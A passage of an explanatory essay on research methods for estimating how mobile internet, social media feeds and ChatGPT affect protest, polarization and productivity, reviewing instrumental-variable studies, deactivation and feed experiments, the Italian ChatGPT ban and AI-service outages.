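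This applies only to the first year after the jump. Effects in later years are harder to defend because the permitted divergence adds up from year to year. With M at 1 and a largest earlier change of 0.7 points, the trends could differ by 1.4 points after two years and 2.1 after three.

Another version of the method suits places that were already drifting apart at a steady rate. It assumes that this trend would have continued, and calculates how sharply the trend would have had to change to account for the result. *Terrorism & Democracy in Burkina-Faso* (2025) uses Rambachan and Roth's approach in a study of how terrorist attacks changed support for democracy and military rule, although support had shown no clear trend before the attacks.

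### Lightning as an instrument

Lightning causes power surges that damage phone masts, and protecting or repairing the equipment is expensive. Networks therefore tend to spread more slowly where lightning is common. *Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2019) used the frequency of lightning as an instrument for the spread of mobile phones in Africa, and Guriev and colleagues adopted it for 3G.

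The lightning instrument works mainly in poorer countries, where companies can less easily afford protection from lightning. In the poorer half of the countries, 3G coverage grew about 3.3 percentage points a year more slowly in regions with a lot of lightning than in other regions. The first stage is reasonably strong, with an F-statistic of 25. With lightning as the instrument, full coverage lowers the index of approval by 33 points in these countries, compared with 12 points without the instrument.

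Guriev and colleagues suggest that the larger figure may be a local effect. People in regions where lightning determined whether a company built a network may have been poorly informed beforehand, so new information influenced them more. Errors in the coverage maps could also have made the ordinary estimate too small.

Even so, the larger figure is hard to accept as the effect on phone users alone. Guriev and colleagues converted it into a persuasion rate and found that 115% of the people who got mobile internet in the poorer countries would have had to change their minds. The estimate makes sense only if mobile internet also influenced people who didn't have it. That is plausible in a village where neighbours watch videos together, but bias in the instrument could also have produced a figure this large.

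The World Bank blog post *Are lightning strikes the new rainfall IV* explains why such bias is a concern. Other researchers have used lightning as an instrument for power cuts, landline telephones, computers and the internet in general. If lightning affects all of these, an estimate of the effect of one may include the effects of the others. Slower growth of 2G probably can't explain the result, because 2G was associated with higher approval, but electricity and television are harder to rule out.

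The post also points out that people notice over the years which places have many storms, so lightning may have influenced where they built cities. Both studies control for geography and population, but the more an instrument depends on such controls, the more the study resembles an ordinary comparison. Neighbouring places also tend to have similar amounts of lightning, which raises the problem that Conley and Kelly found in studies of history.

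### Phones and protest in Africa

The share of Africa's population within reach of a mobile signal rose from 9% in 1998 to 64% in 2012, almost all of it 2G. In 2008, food prices rose by about 12% in both Senegal and Mali, and their economic growth slowed by similar amounts. Senegal, with 74% coverage, had food riots, while Mali, with 7%, had none. The two countries differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove much, so Manacorda and Tesei divided the continent into 10,409 squares, each about 55 kilometres across, and compared squares within the same country.

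They counted protests using three databases of news reports. In the largest, GDELT, software reads the news and records events automatically. Researchers compile the other two, ACLED and SCAD, by hand, and these contain less than a tenth as many protests per person. The model is:

log of protests per person = square's usual level + country's level that year + β₁ × coverage + β₂ × coverage × economic growth

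A negative β₂ means that phones add more protest when the economy does badly. Lightning serves as the instrument for coverage.

On average, phones had no detectable effect on protest, but β₂ was negative in all three databases. When national growth was 4 percentage points lower, protests rose by 23% in GDELT, 9% in ACLED and 8% in SCAD in a square with full coverage relative to one with none. Manacorda and Tesei also estimated the effect of phones at different rates of growth, and found one only where growth was lowest. African economies grew by 4.9% a year on average in this period, so a study of the average effect alone would have missed the effect at low growth.

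This resembles the earlier example in which a technology increased riots only where a conflict already existed. The effect in downturns was also larger in squares where there had been violence between 1989 and 1997, before most of them had phones. It was larger in autocracies and where the state controlled the media. These places may differ in other ways, but the pattern agrees with the studies of enclosure in England and hate crime in Russia.

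Because GDELT begins in 1990, Manacorda and Tesei could run a placebo test on the years before mobile phones. If lightning changed how people reacted to a recession other than through its effect on mobile coverage, it should have done so then too. They found no such relationship until around 2000, and it grew as coverage did. This evidence is stronger than the Captain Swing study could offer because the data include protests from before the technology arrived.

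Phones might also have made protests more likely to reach the news. If so, the additional protests would probably be mostly small, but the number of protesters recorded in SCAD followed the same pattern as the number of protests. In a separate survey, protest participation also rose more among phone users than among other people when economic growth fell, though that comparison doesn't use lightning as an instrument.

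The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A square with one standard deviation more lightning gained only about 3.75 percentage points less coverage over the 15 years, but the estimates compare full coverage with none. Scaling up to that comparison multiplies the effect of lightning, and any bias in it, by about 27. The estimate remained significant only in SCAD when Manacorda and Tesei allowed areas with different populations, weather and night-time light to react differently to growth. It was not significant in any of the three databases when they weighted every square equally instead of giving populous squares more weight.

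Their finding is compatible with the higher approval that Guriev and colleagues found where 2G expanded, because a protest needs only a motivated minority who can reach each other, while a survey reflects the opinions of the majority.

### Newer studies of mobile networks

Ordinary phone calls, not just internet access, may nonetheless affect what people think of their government. *The political consequences of Africa's mobile revolution* (2025) found that mobile coverage reduced trust in government in remote rural areas, and attributed this to calls in which relatives described the economic hardships of city life. *Mobile Internet and the Quality of Elections in Low-Income Democracies* (Yeandle, 2025) found that the spread of 3G in Malawi reduced incumbents' advantage in an election whose result was later overturned.

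*Mobile internet and the rise of political tribalism in Europe* compared 84,564 municipalities in 22 countries between 2007 and 2017. Mobile internet increased support for right-wing populists, mainly in poorer areas. It also increased nationalism and dislike of strangers and minorities. A later version, *Mobile Internet and the Rise of Communitarian Politics*, covers 20 countries and reaches a similar conclusion.

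Mobile internet also changes much besides politics. Jain and Stemper (2025), in *3G Internet and Human Capital Development*, estimate that 3G lowered teenagers' test scores in 82 countries by about a quarter of a year of learning and weakened their social connections. Studies of 3G's arrival estimate the combined effect of everything it brought, so attributing a political change to online news or social media requires further evidence, such as the comparison between censored and uncensored countries.

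### Polarization by age group

Polarization is the political effect that people most often attribute to the internet. It means that supporters of different parties move further apart in their opinions or come to dislike each other more. Nikita Melnikov, one of Guriev's co-authors, studied it in the United States with data on nearly 1.8 million people in 31,499 postal areas. According to the abstract of a talk at the Toulouse School of Economics (2024), Democrats became more liberal and Republicans more conservative after gaining access to 3G.

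Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro had already run a much simpler test in *Greater Internet Use Is Not Associated with Faster Growth in Political Polarization* (2017). If going online polarizes people, polarization should have grown fastest in the groups that went online most. They combined nine measures from national surveys into an index, including how people felt about the other party and how consistently they held liberal or conservative views. Polarization had grown more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, both on the index and on eight of the nine measures, even though the younger group used the internet and social media far more.

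This is strong evidence against the explanation that the internet polarizes each user by about the same amount and accounts for most of the national increase, but the internet could still have had some effect. The comparison assumes that the two age groups would have followed parallel trends without the internet, which is a strong assumption for people born fifty years apart. Older Americans watch more cable news, for example, and cable could have been polarizing them quickly while the internet polarized the young. Melnikov's result could therefore also be right, with 3G adding to an increase that had mostly other causes.

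Spillovers limit the test further. Suppose that 80% of the young and 20% of the old are online, and that polarization rises by 10 points among the young and 12 among the old. A straight line through these two groups implies that going online reduces polarization by 3.3 points. But if arguments on social media also made politicians and television presenters more extreme, and this added 9 points to everyone's polarization, the internet would have caused most of the increase in both groups. The comparison would not detect this effect because it uses only the difference between the groups.

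### Polarization across rich countries

In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2024), Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared twelve rich democracies over four decades. They measured how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards others, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the United States, the gap grew from about 27 points in 1978 to 56 in 2020, the largest increase of the twelve. Polarization also rose in five other countries and fell in the remaining six, including Germany and Sweden.

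Internet use rose steeply in all twelve countries, so it can't be enough on its own to increase polarization everywhere. Polarization in the United States also began rising well before most people were online. But polarization in Germany might have fallen further without the internet, and the internet might have a large effect only when combined with something else, such as a two-party system or partisan television. Phones, for example, affected African protests during recessions but not on average. Twelve countries are too few to test many such combinations.

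Comparing regions within a country can better separate the internet's effect from other national influences, but it also removes any effect the internet had on the whole country. When Guriev and colleagues compared regions only within the same country and year, the estimated effect of 3G shrank. National events that coincided with the arrival of 3G may have inflated the original estimate. Alternatively, people without a signal may have heard on television about a scandal that began online and lost confidence in government too, in which case the smaller estimate leaves out part of the true effect.

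## Experiments that change or remove people's social media feeds

The studies so far relied on circumstances that researchers hadn't arranged, such as a hill in front of a transmitter or a festival in Texas. In a randomized experiment, researchers recruit people who already use a platform, pick some at random to leave it or see a different feed, and later ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment puts roughly equal proportions of angry people, lonely people and people from divided towns in each group, and it also balances traits that nobody thought to measure. If the groups are large and their attitudes later differ, a confounder is very unlikely to be the reason.

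Even with random assignment, these experiments are usually too small and short to detect effects on rare events. If one user in 50,000 commits a hate crime in a given year, a six-week trial with 20,000 people would probably include no such crime in either group. The experiments therefore measure attitudes, knowledge and political activity, and drawing conclusions about violence requires assuming that changes in these outcomes lead to changes in violence.

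### Leaving Facebook before an election

The largest trials of leaving a platform took place before the 2020 US presidential election, when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave academics access to its users and data. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid a random 27% of them $150 each to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The rest got $25 to stay off for one week, so everyone experienced leaving and the groups differed only in the payment and the five additional weeks.

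Some people logged back in. On a typical day in those five weeks, 15 to 20% of the people paid to stay away used the platform, compared with nearly 90% of the others. Allcott and his colleagues therefore used the random assignment as an instrument for actual use, as in the study of doctors' letters and flu vaccination. Their estimates apply to people who would leave for $150. They are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from each other, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

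| Effect of five weeks away | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility between parties | −0.031 (−0.062 to 0.000) | −0.030 (−0.064 to 0.003) |
| Political participation | −0.167 | −0.090 |

Participation clearly fell, but mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Turnout changed by no more than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. Neither platform detectably affected whether people thought the election was fair, although false claims of fraud were circulating widely.

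The reduction in hostility was not significant on either platform once Allcott and colleagues adjusted for the number of outcomes tested, and they describe the effects as close to zero. But the two estimates are almost identical, and their average is about 2.6 times its standard error. Choosing these two estimates after seeing the results makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Still, a very small reduction fits the data better than none.

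In an earlier and much smaller trial, before the 2018 midterm elections, people who left Facebook for a month moved 0.10 standard deviations closer together on political issues. The 2020 trials ruled out a change of 0.04 or more. Allcott and colleagues suggest that in a presidential election people hear so much about politics elsewhere that leaving one platform makes little difference. In France, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* also found that leaving Facebook had almost no effect on hostility between parties or on attitudes to people of North African and other African origin.

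### A week of remembrance in Bosnia and Herzegovina

Leaving Facebook can also worsen people's attitudes toward other ethnic groups. For *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021) ran a trial in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats had fought a war in the 1990s. They chose the week of 7 to 14 July 2019, when the country commemorates the genocide of Bosniaks at Srebrenica and arguments about the war intensify. They expected people who stayed off Facebook that week to think better of other ethnic groups than people who kept using it.

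Instead, regard for other groups was 0.24 standard deviations lower among those who had left Facebook (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.45). People also felt less anxious without Facebook, so a bad mood is not an obvious explanation.

Asimovic and colleagues suggest that the effect depended on what people did instead of using Facebook. Those who left spent more time with friends and family, who in much of the country belong to the same ethnic group. The effect came almost entirely from people in ethnically uniform towns, for whom Facebook may have been one of the few places to come across members of other groups. This fits Levine's point that the effect of removing something depends on what replaces it. However, the researchers thought of comparing towns only after seeing the surprising main result.

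The trial was also small, with 353 people finishing, and dropout was uneven. About 75% of those asked to stay on Facebook finished, but only about 60% of those asked to leave. If the people who refused to give up Facebook for a week were unusually tolerant, their absence would make leaving look harmful. The two groups who finished were similar on almost everything measured beforehand, but random assignment no longer guarantees that they were similar in other ways. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Bosnia and Herzegovina* page, a later trial in Cyprus did not reproduce the main effect, though part of its sample showed the same contrast between mixed and uniform surroundings.

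### Changing what Facebook shows

Other experiments in the Meta collaboration left people on the platforms but changed what they saw. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), some users got a feed with the newest posts first instead of one ordered by the company's algorithm. They spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and saw more political and untrustworthy content on both. They also saw less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

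*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* tested the popular idea that people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. For three months from late September 2020, the researchers showed some of their 23,377 participants less content from like-minded sources. Neither hostility between parties nor extreme opinions declined. A further experiment removed posts that friends had reshared, which changed what people saw but not their opinions, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political advertisements from the feeds of some of their roughly 63,000 participants for six weeks and detected no effect on polarization, turnout or views of the candidates.

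### Moving hostile posts up and down

These changes affected many posts, most of which had little to do with hostility. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted hostile posts directly. They worked without help from X (formerly Twitter) by asking participants to install a browser extension that rearranged the feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

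The experiment, which *Science* published in 2025, took place in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 participants. After three ordinary days, the extension spent a week moving hostile posts far down the feed for some people and adding more of them for others. Two control groups kept their usual feeds. The day after it ended, participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

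| | Change in hostile posts seen | Effect on warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91% | +2.1 degrees (0.2 to 4.1) |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.5 degrees (−4.8 to −0.2) |

Piccardi and colleagues calculate that American attitudes took about three years to change by this much. Most participants didn't notice a change in their feed, so few of them can have been trying to give the expected answer.

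Oddly, adding 23% had as large an effect as removing 91%. The added posts may have been more prominent or more provocative than the removed ones. Chance could also explain it, since both confidence intervals nearly reach zero and an effect a quarter as large would fit the result in the second row. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the two experiments agree on it, as do short surveys shown in the feed. Those surveys also showed more anger and sadness when hostile posts were added, but this difference was gone by the final survey. No one measured whether the change in warmth lasted longer than a day.

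### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Almost everyone in the Meta experiments had used the company's algorithm for years, so the researchers could only take it away. On X, about a quarter of users in 2023 had chosen a chronological feed. This allowed Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, to test the change in both directions. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, again without the company's involvement. The table shows differences from people who kept the feed they already had, in percentage points:

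| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and some people began to follow those activists. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the effect didn't reverse because people who turn the algorithm off still see the accounts they followed through it.

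For any single question, the contrast could be partly due to chance. Both figures for the Trump investigations, for example, are compatible with an effect of 2 or 3 points in each direction. But on an index of all the policy questions, switching the algorithm on moved people by 0.12 standard deviations, with a lower limit of 0.04. The data rule out a reversal of more than about 0.03 when it was switched off.

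However, people's initial feeds were not randomly assigned, and those who actively choose a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues found the same contrast after adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics, but they acknowledge that personality could still matter.

Neither change affected hostility between parties, so the experiment doesn't show that X's algorithm polarizes people in that sense. But it suggests that a null result from removing an algorithm is weak evidence about the effect of introducing it.

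### From individuals to societies

In the 2026 version of their article, Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that experiments like these can't settle what social media has done to society, even when researchers run them perfectly. They give four reasons, and dealing with each would take a different experiment.

An experiment on Facebook during an American election showed users a message that let them share that they had voted and see how many others had. The message produced about 60,000 additional votes among the people who received it and another 280,000 as its influence spread to their friends, so counting only the direct effect would miss more than four fifths of the total. Among the roughly 61 million people in the experiment, even 340,000 votes raised turnout by only about half a percentage point, which is too small an effect for the 2020 deactivation trial to have detected.

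Unrest may depend even less on the average person. Suppose a riot starts in a town of 10,000 once 100 people are willing to join, and a platform raises the number willing from 90 to 110. The platform has caused a riot by changing the attitude of one person in 500, a change that a survey of individuals would almost certainly not detect.

**Effects that do not reverse.** Deactivation trials can miss effects that persist after people stop using social media. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare these trials to asking long-time users of a language-learning app to stop for a week. The users would still speak the language, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. The Facebook outages in Germany raised the same problem. The X experiment is the best evidence that such lasting effects exist, subject to the doubt about who chose which feed.

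**Feedback over time.** Short experiments can miss effects that build up over time. A two-week trial of quitting smoking could suggest that smoking improves mood and controls weight, because people who quit become irritable and gain weight, while the benefits take years to appear. On social media, algorithms adjust to what people click, and people's tastes change in response to what they are shown. Politicians also respond to feedback. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a study that found a 23% rise in incivility among American politicians on Twitter and attributed it partly to the approval their rude tweets received. Changing the feeds of a few thousand readers for a few weeks would not alter that incentive.

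**Spillovers.** People with a chronological feed still see posts that their friends found through the algorithm and shared. In the experiment on like-minded sources, the posts available to participants also came from friends whose own feeds hadn't changed. The treated group therefore remained partly exposed to what the researchers were trying to remove, which makes the measured effect too small. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think this may be one reason why Piccardi's experiment found more of an effect than Meta's did, since Piccardi's removed hostile posts however they had reached the feed.

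### What a small effect rules out

Defenders of these experiments can answer part of this criticism by pointing out that many popular claims about social media concern individuals, for example that a feed full of like-minded posts makes its reader more extreme. If that effect were large and depended on what people are currently reading, three months of a different feed should have made them less extreme, but it didn't. The alternative to an experiment is usually a study that uses an instrument, and the problems with the VKontakte distances showed how fragile instruments can be. Bak-Coleman and colleagues agree that trials are useful for some purposes, such as predicting how a few weeks' break would affect a person.

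The results say much less about slow effects, as a rough calculation shows. Hostility between American parties has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. Suppose Facebook were responsible for all of the current growth, and leaving it stopped the growth without undoing any of the past. Five weeks away would then reduce hostility by:

0.021 × 5/52 ≈ 0.002 standard deviations

The margin of error in the Facebook trial was about 0.031, fifteen times the yearly increase of about 0.002, so the result is compatible with Facebook causing none of that increase or all of it. Detecting an effect of 0.002 would take millions of participants. However, the increase began long before Facebook existed.

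The same arithmetic is a reason not to extrapolate from the small effects that experiments do find. If every five weeks on Facebook added 0.031 standard deviations, hostility would rise by about 0.3 standard deviations a year, about fifteen times faster than it has. Most of any such effect must either level off quickly or fade. Piccardi's experiment produced "three years" of change in one week, and that pace can't continue either.

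Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect the four problems to make most estimates too small. That is plausible for the spillovers they describe, but it isn't a general rule. Their own example of an exaggerated effect is the notes that users attach to misleading posts. The notes worked well in experiments, but on the platform they usually appeared after a post had spread, so they did little to limit how many people saw it. In the Bosnian experiment, participants left Facebook while almost everyone else stayed. If a whole town had left, its people might have found other ways to meet members of other groups, or they might have lost the last contact they had with them.

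If slow feedback or spillovers can explain away every null result, however, no experiment could count as evidence that social media is harmless. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend looking for agreement between methods that rely on different assumptions, which would include the estimates for whole towns and counties in Russia, Germany and the United States. Researchers can also test the spillover argument, which implies that effects should be larger when a whole community changes its feed together.

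### Assigning whole communities

To test this, researchers would assign whole towns, schools or clusters of friends to a treatment instead of assigning individuals. Suppose using a certain feed raises a person's hostility by 2 points, and having friends who use it adds another 6. If researchers remove the feed from scattered individuals, their friends keep it, and hostility falls by only 2 points. If they remove it from whole towns, hostility falls by 8 points, or by 6.5 if a quarter of each person's friends live elsewhere. Assigning whole towns would also let researchers count collective events, such as protests or attacks, instead of asking people about their feelings.

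The disadvantage is a loss of precision, for the reason that made 250 neighbouring towns worth only a dozen. The usual formula for the number of independent people to which a sample is equivalent is:

equivalent sample = people ÷ (1 + (people per town − 1) × similarity within towns)

If an experiment assigns whole towns rather than individuals, similarity among people in the same town reduces its precision. With 40 towns of 500 people and a similarity of only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, a sample of 20,000 is as precise as about 1,800 individually assigned people. The margin of error is more than three times as wide as it would be if all 20,000 were assigned individually. Measuring effects on rare outcomes like riots would require far more than 40 towns.

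Assigning communities, like comparing regions, would still miss any effect that reached the whole country through politicians or television. To detect effects that don't reverse quickly, the trial would also have to last for years or introduce something new instead of taking something away.

Researchers have nonetheless run experiments on communities within the discussion site Reddit and on whole municipalities. Platforms have also long assigned clusters of connected users to the same test group when testing new features, because users influence each other. The academic studies with Meta instead assigned people individually.

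## Studies of AI's effects on politics, conflict and work so far

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request, on 30 November 2022. A year later it had about 100 million weekly users, according to a company figure cited in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It had roughly 700 million by July 2025, according to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026), and in September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in total.

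The way ChatGPT spread matters more for research than how fast it spread. Mobile internet reached regions of the same country years apart, so researchers could compare early regions with late ones. ChatGPT became available almost everywhere on the same day. The countries without access included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, whose politics differ too much from other countries' for a useful comparison.

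People still differ in how much they use AI, but they choose how much, and the differences shrink as use spreads. Suppose AI makes each user 4 points more hostile to political opponents. If 30% of people in one town use it and 10% in another, AI will make average hostility differ by 0.8 points between the towns. Once 90% and 85% use it, a comparison of the towns will show a difference of 0.2 points from AI, even though its effect on each town is much larger than before.

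People who never use AI may still read text that others wrote with it, so it may affect them too. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) faced this problem when testing whether people had begun to say the words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. For each of these words, the researchers built a comparison from other words whose use had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release. If ChatGPT changes language in general, the comparison words change too. To limit this, the researchers used only words that ChatGPT uses neither unusually often nor unusually rarely, and left out close synonyms of the word under study. An unaffected comparison group is harder to find in politics, where everyone hears the same speeches and votes in the same elections.

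Companies sometimes release an AI tool in one country before another. The petition site Change.org released its AI petition-writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before releasing it in Australia, in late 2023. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this delay for a difference-in-differences analysis and found that access to the tool changed the wording of petitions but not how they fared.

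The main analysis used Australia as its only comparison country, and Australia held a divisive referendum on Indigenous representation during those eleven weeks. A second analysis with comparisons from outside Australia gave consistent results, so the referendum is a less likely explanation. But Australians could already ask ChatGPT to write a petition, so the study measures the effect of adding a more convenient tool rather than AI's overall effect on petitioning.

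### Political comments on Reddit

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure ChatGPT's effect on political discussion. It analyses 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people in Reddit's largest political forum. The paper first appeared in January 2026, and the figures below come from the August 2026 version.

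Because everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, the study used the previous year as the comparison. It measured how comments changed between the three months before 30 November 2022 and the three months after, then subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier. This removes seasonal patterns if the two winters would otherwise have been alike.

Wang and colleagues measured the political slant of comments by counting phrases that one party had used more than the other in Congress in 2021, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "gas prices" for Republicans. Scores run from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), and most comments score close to zero. Wang and colleagues classified people as liberal or conservative by the average slant of their comments between June and the start of December 2021.

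Compared with the previous year, liberals' comments moved 0.0030 in the liberal direction and conservatives' comments 0.0026 in the conservative direction. These shifts are less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Wang and colleagues describe them as enough to push a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, but a small shift can do that because so many comments are near zero.

Comments also became slightly less hostile, by about 3% of a standard deviation. A separate measure of toxic language fell too, but the drop was significant only at the 10% level. Wang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made people more civil but pushed the views they expressed further apart.

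The first half of that conclusion does not hold up well. The coefficients they report, including those from a placebo test one year earlier, make it possible to work out the change in each winter separately:

| Change in average slant after 30 November | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 (ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | −0.0003 | +0.0029 | −0.0001 |
| Conservatives | −0.0001 | −0.0029 | −0.0003 |

Slant hardly changed when ChatGPT came out. Almost all of the estimate comes from the winter of 2021, when both groups moved towards the centre. Subtracting that movement makes the groups appear to polarize the following winter.

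The way the researchers classified people probably explains the odd year. Suppose someone with no strong views happened to mention gas prices twice in October 2021. Those comments put him among the conservatives, and they also count in the "before" period of the comparison year. His comments in January will probably be more neutral, so he appears to become more moderate, an effect called regression to the mean. By September 2022 his comments no longer determine his label, so no such drop occurs.

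If this explanation is right, people should also seem to become more partisan when the classification period begins, and in another placebo test they do. The test compares the spring and summer of 2022 with those of 2021. It implies that at the end of May 2021, just as the period began, liberals' comments became 0.0033 more liberal and conservatives' 0.0018 more conservative.

A placebo test should find no effect, but moving the release date back a year gives one about as large as the real effect, in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that Reddit was not already polarizing. However, an effect of that size in either direction suggests that something is wrong with the comparison.

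They also found that the shift was about four times as large among people who seldom commented, and attributed this to heavier use of AI. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, because a label based on a few comments is less reliable. The signs of AI use have a similar problem. Less active liberals appear to have written comments about 3 words longer after ChatGPT's release, but only because their comments had become 3.2 words shorter the winter before. In the winter of the release, the length changed by a fifth of a word.

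The detector that Wang and colleagues used to identify AI-assisted comments is also of little help. It gave the average comment only a 29% probability of being written by a human, although three quarters of the period they studied came before ChatGPT existed. Their finding that AI-assisted replies tend to echo the post they respond to may therefore reflect a style of writing more than the use of AI.

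The fall in hostility is more credible, because it occurred in the winter of 2022 itself and the classification did not depend on hostility. But hostility may have fallen because an election campaign ended, not because ChatGPT was released. The United States held midterm elections on 8 November 2022, so most of the "before" period fell during the campaign and the "after" period did not. The comparison year had no national election. Wang and colleagues tested whether the midterms could explain the change in slant, but report no such test for hostility.

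Hostility also fell most among frequent commenters, who showed little sign of using AI, and it fell in comments the detector classed as human. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments made everyone more polite. This spillover is possible, but a cause unrelated to AI would produce the same pattern.

### When politics changes how people use AI

Political events also affect how people use AI, which makes it risky to treat AI use as a cause. Zu examined 4.3 million conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them. Most of these users wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and few stated an opinion.

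Zu then compared conversations just before and after the Associated Press declared, on 6 November 2024, that Donald Trump had won the presidential election. Americans did not bring up politics much more often, but when they did, they expressed more opinions, used more emotional language and took more extreme positions. Conversations in other countries showed no comparable change.

The conversations come from people who agreed to share them, so they do not represent all users. A researcher who found angrier conversations with AI in tense places could easily conclude that the conversations caused the tension, when the tension had made the conversations angrier.

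### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Since researchers can rarely find people whom AI has not reached, some have studied what happens when people lose it. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban lasted until late April. Three analyses compare programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere, using public records from GitHub, a site where people store and share code:

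| | Compared with | Period after the ban began | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria, France | First two working days | Software releases down about 50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | First four working days | No clear change in overall output |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | France, Portugal | Four weeks of ban, four weeks after | Productivity down 6.4% |

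The first result, from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), applies only to programmers who listed an employer or other organization. On a normal day, only about 2.4% of these programmers published a release, which is a finished version of a program. Three broader measures of their activity showed no significant change.

The 2024 version replaces the first and covers over 36,000 programmers. Kreitmeir and Raschky find that less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to be active in the two working days after the ban began, and that project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. They suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code they could not easily correct, or had distracted them.

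In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied 88,022 programmers over a longer period and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that losing ChatGPT lowered productivity, especially among beginners, and reduced the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, programmers reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6% more. They argue that a few days are too short to see the effect on projects that take weeks.

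That is a fair point, but a longer period also leaves more time for something else to happen in Italy. Studying many programmers does little to solve this problem, because the ban affected only one country. Kreitmeir and Raschky calculate their margins of error as if nothing else affected Italian programmers as a group, which probably makes the results look more precise than they are. They did avoid the Easter weekend, and they found no similar effects in two placebo periods, one of them in the week before Easter 2022.

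Many Italians also bypassed the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in the days after it began. So did use of Tor, a network that hides where people connect from. Other AI tools, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, remained available.

These workarounds would usually make the effect of ChatGPT look smaller than it was. If 40% of the programmers who used ChatGPT had kept their access, for example, a measured fall of 6.4% would imply a fall of nearly 11% if all of them had lost it. But no one knows the true proportion, so in instrumental-variable terms the ban has no measured first stage. Bonabi and colleagues report checks suggesting that workarounds had little influence on their results.

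None of the three analyses measured political attitudes, protest or hostility. Researchers could still compare Italian political posts from April 2023 with those from other countries, but ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, and they could learn little from a month without it about the effects of using it for years.

### Outages of AI services

Outages are more useful than a single ban because there are many of them on different dates, so a coincidence on any one day matters much less. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compiles a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers in 2025 and 2026. Of these, 709 were disruptions at companies that develop AI models and lasted between an hour and a day.

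Wu used the registry to study automated trading on Ethereum, a public ledger on which people exchange digital currencies and run programs. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, about a third fewer operators than usual released a new trading program. Releases recovered within three days. Programs that were already running kept trading at about their normal rate, and the same operators kept creating other kinds of programs as usual. This is good evidence that operators used AI to write their trading programs but did not need it to run them.

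Liquidations, in which a program seizes the collateral behind a risky loan, unexpectedly fell to between a quarter and a half of their usual number during outages, although the programs that carry them out should not depend on AI. Liquidations come in bursts when prices move sharply, so the outages may have happened to fall in quiet periods. Wu considers several explanations but does not settle on one. Even when a study includes more than 150 outages, they can coincide with other influences.

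When a chatbot outage coincides with political unrest, the timing might not be accidental. A disputed election result or a terrorist attack could send millions of people to the chatbot at once and overload it, causing an outage just when unrest was most likely. To study political outcomes, a researcher would need outages with a known technical cause unrelated to demand.

People may also switch to another chatbot during an outage, and Wu cannot tell from the data whether they did. As with the Facebook outages in Germany, losing AI for a few hours does not undo what people have already learned from it. Wu cites a study in which customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down.

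### Jobs exposed to AI

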